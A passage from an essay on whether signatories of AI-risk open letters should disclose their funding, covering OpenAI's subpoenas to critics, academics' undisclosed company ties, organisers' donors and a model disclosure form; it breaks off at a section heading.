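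OpenAI's suspicions seem to have been mostly wrong. It suspected a link between CANI and Musk partly because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The couple who owned the house explained that their street used to be called Tesla Street. Encode did have a thin connection to Musk. According to a newsletter reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Encode had received money from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk advises. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that its staff had never spoken to him, which is compatible with the newsletter's account.

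The dispute burdened the recipients even though they handed over little. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Insurers refused to cover the Midas Project, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Johnston called this "another way of constraining speech". CANI faced a second proceeding because OpenAI complained to California's political ethics commission that CANI had broken lobbying laws and had hidden ties to Musk, according to KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*, relaying Politico's report. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

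The matter ended without a clear result. In August 2025 a judge who had allowed OpenAI to gather evidence about Musk's attempts to buy it said the court was reconsidering, after seeing how much the company had requested. Encode objected in writing and produced nothing, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Johnston also avoided turning over everything OpenAI had requested. Kwon wrote in October that discovery had closed with most of the company's questions unanswered.

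OpenAI completed its restructuring later that month, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*. Musk's own case failed in May 2026. The jury took less than two hours to reach a unanimous verdict against him, according to TIME's *Musk's Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI's Struggles*. The judge dismissed the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a ruling on whether the non-profits had to name their funders.

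### Voluntary and compelled disclosure

The recipients objected much more to the force and breadth of OpenAI's demands than to being asked about money. Johnston said he would have happily answered if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him. Calvin conceded that OpenAI might have been able to claim good faith if it had asked Encode only about its funders and its contacts with Musk. In what he called an amateur legal analysis, Mowshowitz objected to the request to identify every funder but not to the one about Musk's donations. He relied partly on American court decisions that protect people's freedom to associate in private. One was *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that California could not require charities to give the state the names of their major donors.

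The episode therefore counts heavily against compelled disclosure, at least when a wealthy opponent does the compelling. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the requests would be "chilling" and that the groups would face large legal bills whether they complied or fought. Courts can refuse to enforce such demands, but a small group has to find a lawyer first. In 2026, a court blocked a subpoena from a state attorney general, according to Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026).

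A funding disclosure beneath a statement is much milder than what happened to Encode and the Midas Project. The signatory has chosen to appear in public, describes only her own funding and can decline by not signing. If her grant came from Coefficient Giving, the funder has probably published it already. Nothing in those two cases suggests that volunteering this information would lead to a visit from a sheriff's deputy.

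Disclosing funding voluntarily might not prevent a subpoena. The San Francisco Foundation received one from OpenAI months after telling the company's representatives that it had no financial or other relationship with Musk. But Kwon cited Encode's incomplete disclosure as a reason for suspicion, so a full list of donors would have removed one of his arguments. Disclosure still seems to offer little protection from a company that has other pretexts.

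Disclosure can help people who want to dismiss a signatory. Goertzel used Coxon's alleged scholarship against him, and a published list would let other critics do the same without searching foundation filings. Supporters of disclosure can answer that suspected concealment is also risky, since Coxon's denial of outside help attracted hostile coverage. Nobody has measured how many people a funding question would deter from signing, but it would probably deter some, particularly employees of AI companies, whom thezvi describes as already under pressure not to discuss the danger.

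Much depends on how the organiser enforces the requirement. If it turns away anyone who won't answer, it compels them in a weak sense, and it may lose people who are merely cautious as well as those with a conflict of interest. It could instead print "not stated" beside their names and let readers interpret that themselves.

An organiser that plans to print a funder's name should ask only for that name, so that its records contain only what readers can already see. OpenAI's demand covered private information about people who had only signed the Midas Project's letter, and a file of several hundred funding histories would be a far more attractive target.

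## The case for one rule covering every interest

Caruso's disclaimer covers one kind of donor and leaves out salaries, shares and consulting fees from the companies whose products a statement concerns. The alternative is to ask every signatory who employs them, what shares they hold, whom they advise for a fee, who pays for their research and which political groups they have given money to. The same questions would go to people who sign texts arguing that the danger is exaggerated or that governments should wait before regulating.

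The case for one rule rests mostly on premises that supporters of disclosure already accept, and these apply whether the money comes from a foundation or a company. Anyone who wants researchers to disclose grants but doesn't want executives to disclose shares needs a further reason. A fair reason to exempt chief executives is that everybody knows they hold shares, whereas few people know who pays for a professor's laboratory. But that reason doesn't cover professors who have also founded companies, and they were at the centre of the closest precedent in AI policy.

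### Five academics and their companies

On 24 September 2024, seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), a short article that touched on the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom was then deciding whether to sign the bill, and he vetoed it a few days later. The academics argued that evidence of a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers make major commitments. They also asked for more research on AI risks, more transparency from developers and a system for reporting harms after release. The article gave each author's university or research institute and nothing else about them.

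In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell objected that five of the seventeen had undisclosed ties to companies that future AI regulation might affect.

| Author | Affiliation in the article | Company tie |
|---|---|---|
| Fei-Fei Li | Stanford | Co-founder of World Labs |
| Percy Liang | Stanford | Co-founder of Together AI |
| Joelle Pineau | McGill | Vice president of AI research at Meta |
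| Ion Stoica | UC Berkeley | Co-founder of Databricks and Anyscale |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Inria | Co-founder of :probabl |

In October 2024, before the critics' paper appeared, the authors added a disclaimer that read in part, "Several authors have unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation." They also wrote that the article expressed only their personal views. The critics thought this insufficient because it still did not disclose the conflicts. Readers would learn that some of the seventeen had other affiliations, but not which people or which companies. The wording was also unfair to authors who had no such ties, because readers could not tell them apart from the rest.

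Casper and colleagues called the ties "conveniently hidden", which is a little strong, since Pineau's job at Meta was no secret and a search would have turned up the other companies. Opponents of Caruso's disclaimer say the same about Coefficient Giving's grants. The reply in both cases is that a policymaker reading a four-page article will probably not run seventeen searches.

The authors do not seem to have answered the charge directly. In July 2025 they published an expanded version with three more authors and much more specific acknowledgements. There they named the companies of Li, Stoica and Liang and listed ties that the critics had not mentioned, including Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta, Yejin Choi's consulting for Nvidia and Dawn Song's company, Oasis Labs. Some of these ties may have begun after the 2024 article. Even so, the authors listed more ties than outsiders had, which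 is a good reason to ask signatories themselves.

### The critics' own funding

The critics did not disclose their own funding either. In their acknowledgements, they thank nine people for discussions, including Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, who had signed the article they criticized, but they name no source of funding. They also published *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* as a blog post for a machine-learning conference, where they repeated the charge and again did not disclose their funding.

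All three had received support from funders interested in AI risk:

- Stephen Casper held a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, according to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), a biography for a conference in Singapore. The institute's own profile, Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Casper*, describes him as an effective altruist.
- Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 over four years for David Krueger's research at the University of Cambridge. A later grant page dates its support for him to April 2021.
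- Dylan Hadfield-Menell's research group at MIT was the beneficiary of a $30,000 grant in September 2024, five months before the paper. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* shows that the money went through that organisation and followed earlier support in March. Hadfield-Menell also appears in Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* as a 2022 fellow of AI2050, a programme funded by the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

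According to the Singapore biography, Casper also held a post at the UK's AI Safety Institute in April 2025. The paper recommends that governments create such institutes, so a rule covering every interest would have to include public employers too.

The critics could reply that regulation can cost a company money, whereas the Future of Life Institute earns nothing when a bill passes. That may justify asking about company ties first, but it is a weaker reason to omit the grants. The critics' own test was whether a policymaker might read an explicitly political article very differently if she knew about its authors' ties. She might well do so if she learned that three advocates of regulation had all received money from funders worried about AI.

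She might be more surprised to learn that effective-altruism donors had also funded the other side. Good Ventures' *Stanford University* records $1,337,600 for research led by Percy Liang between 2017 and 2021, after a $25,000 planning grant. Open Philanthropy later recommended $1.5 million for his work on AI safety and $2,937,000 for a benchmark of what AI agents can do in cyberattacks. The four grants total about $5.8 million, roughly twenty times the combined value of the two grants dated above for Krueger and Hadfield-Menell. Open Philanthropy also recommended $330,000 for research by Dawn Song. The money went to universities, and much of it would have paid for students and equipment.

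Caruso's disclaimer would therefore have put a note beside people on both sides of this dispute, Liang and Song on one and Krueger and Hadfield-Menell on the other. It would not have disclosed Pineau's job at Meta. Casper would have had a note only if the organiser counted the Future of Life Institute as "EA-affiliated". A reader who assumed that Open Philanthropy grantees favoured quick regulation would have been wrong about Liang, its largest recipient here. Under the uniform rule, that reader would have seen Liang's company listed beside his grants and had less reason to guess his opinion from either.

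### The philosophers' letter

The 2026 open letter asking philosophy journals to require disclosure of industry ties comes closer to a general rule. Cailin O'Connor, of the University of California, Irvine, and Craig Callender, of the University of California, San Diego, who both study how industries mislead the public about science, wrote the letter. They explained their reasons in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* ("COI" stands for conflict of interest).

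Their main example is the tobacco industry, which gained influence partly by funding respectable research. A soft-drinks company can do the same by funding studies of exercise, which draw attention away from sugar, without asking any scientist to falsify a result. This selection effect is like the one critics attribute to EA funders, except that the company has a product to sell.

*Philosophy's Alignment Problem* quotes some of the letter's more demanding requests, including retroactive disclosure and disclosure of "close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies". According to the essay, the letter also recommends disclosure for all externally funded research, which would include research funded by charities. O'Connor and Callender name Open Philanthropy among the private funders that entered philosophy without the discipline developing suitable policies, but they focus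 mainly on industry. In the discussion below the post, O'Connor argued that industry influence differs from political or religious commitment because companies are often trying to protect a dangerous product.

In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, the fullest published objection, a philosopher enthusiastic about AI accepts the basic requirement but argues that the letter focuses on the wrong funders. The essay argues that the Mellon Foundation, which dominates funding for the humanities, does more than Google to decide which questions philosophers ask. It also suggests that disclosure has little effect when readers share the funder's outlook, comparing it to telling the choir that the church pays you. The same problem would arise with AI risk statements. On LessWrong, a grant from Coefficient Giving might count in a signatory's favour, while David Sacks would presumably count it against them.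 The essay ends by disclosing support from the John Templeton Foundation, the kind of tie it argues readers should know about.

Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to telling readers this, but he worried that disclosure might later lead journals to refuse papers by people like him. Callender replied that he and O'Connor were advocating only transparency, though he thought cutting ties was sometimes justified, as with tobacco.

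Patrick Lin, who signed the letter, was more concerned about the burden. He doubted he could work out who had sponsored all his conference trips over twenty years. O'Connor answered that professors in California already had to disclose such travel, but Lin, another professor in California, disagreed about what the rules required. If two academics who have thought about disclosure can't agree on whether a paid flight counts, an organiser who asks only for "relevant interests" will get inconsistent answers.

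Lin also pointed out that the journal *Science* requires authors to disclose personal beliefs that might bias the publication process. A rule covering every interest is therefore hard to limit to money. A workable rule would probably cover money and formal posts but not beliefs, which would leave some important influences undisclosed.

### How common company money is

Company money is common enough in computer science that a uniform rule would affect many more signatories than Caruso's disclaimer would. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which found that a large majority of the computer science faculty it examined had at some point worked for a big technology company or received direct funding or an award from one. The finding is old, and its measure is broad enough to count both a professor who once had a summer job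 at Google and one whose laboratory depends on Google.

In another older study, Thilo Hagendorff and Kristof Meding examined almost 11,000 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, published over five years in the 2010s. They found that collaborations between universities and companies were growing, but authors rarely disclosed conflicts of interest.

More recent figures tend to measure companies' research output rather than their payments to academics. Casper and colleagues report that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers accepted at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. This confirms that companies do much of the research themselves, but it doesn't update the earlier estimate of how many professors have taken company money.

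If that estimate is still roughly right, a note reading "has received money from a technology company" would appear beside most of the computer scientists on a list. Readers would learn something about the field but very little about any one signatory. They would also need to know whether the tie was current and how large it was, which medical journals try to find out through their disclosure forms. On a letter signed only by AI company employees, such as the July 2026 letter, a note about salary would not distinguish one signatory from another, though a note about shares might.

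### Money given to politics

Questions about income also leave out the money that signatories give away. OpenAI president Greg Brockman was one of six technology executives who signed President Trump's voluntary AI safety accord in September 2026. He and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that the group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and was spending on at least 48 congressional races.

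OpenAI said the Brockmans had given the money in a personal capacity. Brockman had written in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation", and the New York Times reported in September that the couple had backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million. So the donation doesn't prove that he signed the accord insincerely. But someone judging how well his signature reflects OpenAI's attitude to regulation would surely want to know about the donation, and they couldn't learn of it from his job title.

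The other side has a similar problem. Public First Action campaigns for AI safeguards, and one of its main demands is transparency from AI companies. Super PACs must name their donors, but Public First Action's type of non-profit need not. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to allied super PACs. Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million on condition that it not be used to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from others. Reuters later put Anthropic's total at $40 million or more.

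Six people had given directly to the super PACs, and their names were public. One was Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic. The largest individual donor, Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley, had given $500,000 to counter the industry's political spending. He told Transformer that routing donations through a non-profit "seems pretty standard". The practice is legal and fairly common, but Leading the Future named all the donors to its super PAC. Its own transparency was incomplete, however, because it also funded Build American AI, a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Since Transformer calls for transparency about donors, it is fair to ask who funds the publication, which the article does not state.

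Political donations are the hardest item for a uniform rule to cover. A signatory who gave anonymously to Public First Action has a legal right to remain anonymous, and an organiser who insisted on an answer would be asking for more than election law requires. Limiting the question to donations already on the public record would avoid that problem, but the rule would then cover Brockman's and Cohen's gifts and omit the anonymous ones, which readers have no other way to discover.

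### Whether the answer would disappear in the list

The obvious practical objection is length. If 350 signatories each reported four ties, the organiser would have to print 1,400 entries beneath a 22-word sentence. The senator's aide would probably not read them. The EA grants that prompted Caruso's request would be scattered among old consulting jobs and travel expenses, so an organiser could use full disclosure to hide a common funder.

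J.P. Loo, a commenter on O'Connor and Callender's post, suggested a standing register of interests. Authors would record their ties there and refer readers to it, without having to update old papers whenever their circumstances changed. A register would keep the page of an AI statement short and spare signatories from completing a new form for every letter. However, somebody would have to maintain it, and most readers would never open it.

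Grouping the ties by source would help more. Caruso's request matters largely because several signatories may depend on the same donor, and a list arranged by surname makes that hard to see. An organiser could add one line stating that, of 350 signatories, 120 worked for AI developers, 45 held research grants from Coefficient Giving and 30 had founded AI companies (these numbers are invented). Readers could take that in within a few seconds, then check the full list if they wanted to know about a particular person. The summary would address the original complaint better than Caruso's disclaimer, because readers could compare the number of signatories with ties to the foundation with the number with ties to AI companies.

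Applying the rule equally to warnings and reassurances would be harder. Warnings often appear as lists of names, with an organiser who can ask everyone the same questions. Reassurances often come from one person writing alone, with no organiser to ask about their interests. In a 2024 post, for example, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that policymakers should not depart from existing regulation until they understood the additional risks of AI. His employer invests in OpenAI, and the firm and its two founders have given a combined $50 million to Leading the Future, according to Reuters.

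A rule for signed statements would therefore apply mostly to people who warn about AI, even if its wording were neutral. The statements' organisers could refuse to disclose anything until the industry did the same, but then readers would learn nothing about either side's interests. The dispute over the 2024 article suggests that pressure can bring about disclosure without a common authority. The article at first carried no disclosure, then a vague disclaimer, and within ten months a list of named companies.

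## Which ties exist on real letters, and what a disclosure would list

An organiser that wants to be open about money can start by disclosing its own donors, since it already knows who they are. Four well-known statements give an idea of how often organisers do this: the pause letter of March 2023, the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, the call to prohibit superintelligence of October 2025 and *Pacing the Frontier* of July 2026. EA funders have given money to an organiser or supporter of each statement, but in two cases the largest donor by far was someone else.

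### The organisers and their donors

The Future of Life Institute organised both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signatories first heard of the letter when the institute asked them to sign. The FAQs cover hype, foreign competition and some malicious additions to the list of signatories, but not who funds the institute. If a donor influenced the wording, it must have been through the staff or those advisers, so questions about money matter more for Bengio and Russell than for most of the roughly 1,500 professors who signed.

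Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* described the Musk Foundation as a major donor to the institute, and Elon Musk had signed the letter. But Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given far more. According to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, his 2021 gift of cryptocurrency was worth $665.8 million. In 2023 the institute took in $624,714, nearly all of it from one person, and used Buterin's gift to cover that year's deficit.

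The EA funders gave far less than Buterin. An EA Forum entry on the institute lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and at least $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy's contribution is less than a third of one per cent of the value InfluenceWatch gives for Buterin's. Matsakis correctly reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy partly funded the institute. A disclaimer saying so beneath the pause letter would also have been accurate, but it would have directed readers to a minor donor. A funding line needs to show each donor's name and roughly how much they gave.

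Jaan Tallinn is harder to classify because he is one of the Future of Life Institute's five founders, has given it money and sits on its board. An earlier edition of the institute's *Finances*, with figures for 2024, stated that donors do not influence the institute's positions, "With the exception of Jaan Tallinn". The current edition states that Tallinn is one of five directors who share in decisions, that the institute's conflict-of-interest rules bind all five equally, and that no other donor influences its positions. The substance is the same in both versions, since a past donor has a vote.

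The institute is otherwise fairly open. It publishes its spending and refuses money from governments, large technology companies and anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to charitable organisations. Because it gives away so much, it may well be funding some of the people it asks to sign, as with the fellowship it gave Stephen Casper. A disclosure should therefore list its grants too.

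The Future of Life Institute published none of this with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which now has 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute put an email address for enquiries beside the text but nothing about its donors. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) called the institute the world's oldest and largest AI think tank and didn't mention donors either.

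The Center for AI Safety also did not list its funding on the page with its statement, although Open Philanthropy had given it $5.2 million a few months before. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a biography written for a conference in Singapore, lists Tallinn as a member of the Center's board. Because the biography is undated, it doesn't establish that he was a director when the Center published the statement.

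*Pacing the Frontier* was a letter from employees of AI companies. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He stressed that the letter asks the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, and does not call for a slowdown now. He counted 1,224 signatories the day after publication, by which time OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The Stanford Review quoted an acknowledgement of "organizational support" from two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. The text of the letter does not mention money, but readers could at least learn from the acknowledgement whom to ask about it.

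Encode's *Donate* page lists seven funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Encode refuses money from corporations and from executives at the leading AI companies, but it has accepted donations from rank-and-file employees at all of those AI companies. Some signatories may therefore have donated to a group that supported their letter, and Caruso's disclaimer would not cover those donations.

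| Statement | Organiser or supporter | Known donors | Donors named with the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Mainly Buterin; also the Musk Foundation, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Not in the FAQ |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | As for the pause letter | No |
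| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Encode and Guidelight, as supporters | Encode: seven named funders and some individuals. Guidelight: not established | Not in the letter's text |

### Twenty scientists from the 2023 list

Signatories' funding is much harder to trace. The first twenty people the Center for AI Safety labelled "AI Scientists" include the heads of two AI companies, two retired professors and four academics in China. The table groups them by what is already documented. The last row lists people whose grants still need checking, so they may have received some.

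| Documented tie | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Company post shown on the list | Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever, Igor Babuschkin, Shane Legg, James Manyika, David Silver, Tony Wu |
| Grant from an EA funder for the signatory's own research | Dawn Song |
| Own company, not shown on the list | Dawn Song |
| Grants and shares still to be checked | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng, Xianyuan Zhan, Albert Efimov, Jianyi Zhang, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell, Andrew Barto, Jaime Fernández Fisac |

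Song's row depends on how we define a direct tie. Open Philanthropy recommended $330,000 for her research, but a university received the money. A strict definition would make this tie indirect, along with almost every research grant to an academic. It is more sensible to call a grant direct when the funder gave it for a named person's work, regardless of who received the money.

Some of the company posts also involve EA money. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive. Tallinn was once an investor director of DeepMind, which Hassabis and Legg founded. These investments differ from research grants because investors expect a return, and Google had owned DeepMind for years by 2023. Still, a disclaimer limited to research money would leave out some of the larger sums that EA donors have put into signatories' organisations.

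The 2023 list is also out of date. The Center listed Song and Dragan only as professors at Berkeley, but by the July 2026 letter, Song was a vice-president at Meta and Dragan a vice-president at Google, according to the signatories copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Sutskever has moved from OpenAI to Safe Superintelligence, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. At least ten of the twenty have now held a company post. The Center could not have disclosed these later jobs in 2023, but the list would mislead anyone reading it today about Song and Dragan.

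To complete the last row, someone would have to search the grant records of Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the regranting bodies for each person's name, university and research centre. Bengio, Russell and Dragan would be good to start with, because senior academics in AI safety often work in centres with large outside grants. The centres' funding pages might settle some cases if they list funders from May 2023 as well as current ones.

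Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, publishes a good example of such a page. *Our Funding* gives the date and amount of each grant and often the purpose, a level of detail few centres provide. Its nine entries for Coefficient Giving since June 2022 add up to about $48 million. It lists $600,000 from Tallinn separately from the grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so a search for the fund alone would miss the gift, even though the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* identifies Tallinn as the fund's backer. It also lists $200,000 from the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, which reached Epoch through the regranting platform Manifund.

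An entry of "none found" doesn't rule out a tie. A private gift may never appear in a database, and a payment from a regranting body may appear only under that body's name. A search can also turn up the wrong person when a surname is common, and two of the twenty are called Zhang. The entry should name the databases and the date of the search so that someone else could repeat the search.

Even a complete search of these twenty would reveal little about the other signatories. The Center seems to have placed its best-known names first, and they are more likely than others to run companies or hold secure professorships. Doctoral students and staff at small non-profits, who depend more on grants, are probably listed further down. A random sample of twenty would also be small. If a perfect search of that sample found no EA grants, as many as 47 people on a list of 350 could still have one, at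 the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

### The Stanford Review's method

The Stanford Review, a student publication, took a much broader view of ties in its investigation of *Pacing the Frontier*. It alleged that EA-affiliated researchers, politicians and executives had used the letter, the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation in a premeditated effort to win support for slowing AI. Its evidence includes grants, EA Forum accounts, former jobs, conference talks, political donations, shared housing, a marriage and a past romance.

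Some of the financial evidence is sound. Encode lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among its funders. Page Hedley of Guidelight advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which, according to the Review, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. If the institute pays him, he has a current indirect tie that belongs in a disclosure.

Another claim about Hedley is weaker. He was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025, and the Review added that Longview had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in November 2022, so the money must have arrived well before Hedley did, and it is poor evidence of who influences him now.

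The forum accounts are even weaker ties, because anyone can open one, and critics of the movement do. Caruso, who asked for the disclaimer, would need one himself under this test, because he has posted on the EA Forum to complain about conflicts of interest in AI safety. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* offers a more usable rule for a newsroom that covers AI. Its reporters must disclose financial and romantic relationships that create a conflict, but not friendships. Under that rule, a reporter would disclose a spouse's job at an AI company, but not a forum account or a former flatmate.

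The Review also reads too much into the ties it finds. AI safety is a small field with few funders, so a search that counts every job, friendship and forum account will connect almost any two people in it. If such a search found a tie in every coordinated campaign and in 95 per cent of ordinary ones, finding a tie would raise the odds of coordination by only about 5 per cent. To show that the letter's supporters were unusually well connected, the Review would have needed to run the same search on a comparable group who had nothing to do with the letter.

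Two of the Review's claims about individuals also need correction or support. One is that Tallinn founded the Future of Life Institute and currently leads it. He helped found it, but the institute's *Our people* lists Anthony Aguirre as president and chief executive, Max Tegmark as chair, and Tallinn as one of the other directors. The Review could fairly have written that a past donor helps govern the institute.

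Steven Adler, Guidelight's founder, once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute. The Review called the institute's founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist", but cited no membership, statement or grant as evidence. Crawford is best known for his part in progress studies, a separate movement concerned with the causes of technological and economic growth. He may also be an effective altruist, since people can belong to both movements. Even so, a former employer's beliefs would be a very distant tie for Adler.

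The Review also wrongly reported that the letter called on the government to slow AI development, when the signatories had asked only for the tools to do so. Most of the people the Review investigated had neither organised nor signed the letter. Several worked for METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack and published their findings a month after the letter.

Despite all this effort, the Review missed a relevant tie among the signatories themselves. Victoria Krakovna signed *Pacing the Frontier* as a research scientist at Google. She is also a director of the Future of Life Institute, which funds Encode, one of the letter's supporters. This is not improper, and she presumably signed because she agreed with the letter. But the tie is easy to verify, and a reader who saw only "Google" beside her name would not know about it.

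### A model form

A practical disclosure form would have to leave out most of what the Review collected. The version below is a suggestion, and another organiser might reasonably choose different figures. It covers the three years before signing, the period that many medical journals use, plus any job the signatory has already accepted. The minimum is $5,000 in total from one source. Transformer's limit of about $50 on gifts makes sense for reporters, but it would require professors to list every conference dinner.

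| Category | What to list |
|---|---|
| Paid work | Jobs, consulting and fees from companies that build AI or groups that campaign about it |
| Shares | Current shares or options in companies that build AI |
| Direct grants | Money for the signatory, or for a project that names them, whoever holds the account |
| Indirect grants | Any funder that provides more than a tenth of the budget of the team or centre that pays the signatory |
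| Board seats | Seats at the organiser or one of its funders, paid or unpaid, with no minimum sum |
| Political gifts | Donations already on the public record to groups that campaign about AI |

Signatories would report amounts in three bands: under $50,000, from $50,000 to $1 million, and over $1 million. They may not know the exact value of shares in a private company, but they can usually pick the right band. The bands also let a reader see that an engineer's shares are worth far more than a student's fellowship. For indirect grants, the form should allow "don't know", because a junior researcher may never have seen her centre's accounts.

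Here are the entries for five invented signatories.

| Signatory | Printed entry |
|---|---|
| Retired professor of engineering | Nothing to declare |
| Doctoral student | Direct: Coefficient Giving fellowship, under $50,000 |
| Policy analyst at a safety non-profit | Indirect: Coefficient Giving provides about half of employer's budget |
| Engineer at an AI company | Salary, $50,000 to $1 million; shares in employer, over $1 million; unpaid board seat at a charity that funds the organiser |
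| Professor with a start-up | Shares in own AI company, over $1 million; direct: Survival and Flourishing Fund grant to her university for her project, $50,000 to $1 million |

The disclosures don't mention that the student has had an EA Forum account since he was sixteen, or that the analyst shares a flat with someone from Anthropic. The professor also leaves out a $1,500 flight that an EA group paid for in 2016, because the payment is too small and too old to list. The retired engineer gives a tenth of his pension to charities that EA groups recommend, but the form doesn't cover that either, because it excludes beliefs.

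Of the 1,134 people in akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list, 267 had withheld their names and appeared only with an employer, as in "Anonymous — Meta". Another signatory appeared as Roon, the name he uses online. He said that he had signed with his real name and the organisers had thought "roon" was cooler. A full entry with a grant, a start-up and a board seat could easily identify someone who had asked not to be named. For anyone who withholds their name, the organiser should print only the employer, which is the most important tie on a letter from company staff.

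### The work for 350 names

Nobody appears to have timed such an exercise, so this estimate rests on assumptions. If each of 350 signatories spends fifteen minutes on the form, they spend about 88 hours between them. The organiser might need five minutes to read and format each answer, and another half an hour for the one in five that raises a question. That comes to 64 hours, or eight working days. Checking each answer against the grant databases, at ten minutes a name, would bring the organiser's total to about three weeks.

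Longer lists take proportionately more time. Without the database checks, one person would need nearly six weeks for the 1,224 signatories in Mowshowitz's count and about seven years for the 71,390 on the superintelligence statement. An organiser can't ask that many signatories, and there would be little point, because readers don't rely on the judgement of the 60,000th signatory.

An organiser could write a short statement about its own funding in perhaps ten minutes, however many people sign. For the pause letter it might have read: "Most of our funding comes from a 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin. Other donors have included the Musk Foundation, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund." The organiser can check the statement against its own accounts and needs nobody's permission to publish it. Readers would learn who paid for the campaign, but not about Song's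 grant, the engineer's shares or Krakovna's seat on the board of a donor.

The organiser could combine the two by sending the form only to people it presents as experts. The Center for AI Safety labelled 29 of its first 50 signatories "AI Scientists". At eleven minutes each, their forms would take the Center a little over five hours.

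## Whether grants change what researchers say about AI risk

A funding note beside a signatory's name is worth printing only if grants affect what researchers say or which researchers the public hears from. Grants could do this in three ways, and each would leave different evidence.

### Shading, silence and selection

Suppose a researcher with a grant from Coefficient Giving tests whether a language model helps amateurs plan an attack, and the results are ambiguous. She might call the risk "concerning" rather than "unclear" because her grant is up for renewal, perhaps without noticing that she is doing it. Or she might report the results faithfully but abandon an essay on why her funder exaggerates the danger, for fear of losing its support. The grant may also have changed nothing about her, if she was worried about AI long before she applied and the funder chose her over an equally able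 colleague who wasn't.

| Route | What happens | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Shading | A researcher words a conclusion to please the funder | Her stated views move towards the funder's after her first grant, while those of similar researchers without grants do not |
| Silence | A researcher keeps criticism to herself | She says things anonymously, or after the grant ends, that she did not say under her own name while she held it |
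| Selection | The funder picks people who already agree | Recipients held their views before they applied, and those views differ from the views of applicants the funder rejected |

In all three cases, funded researchers would express more alarm, on average, than other researchers, so a simple comparison of the two groups can't show which case applies. The distinction matters in practice. For example, longer grants might make a nervous researcher more willing to speak, but they wouldn't affect selection.

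### What medicine can and cannot show

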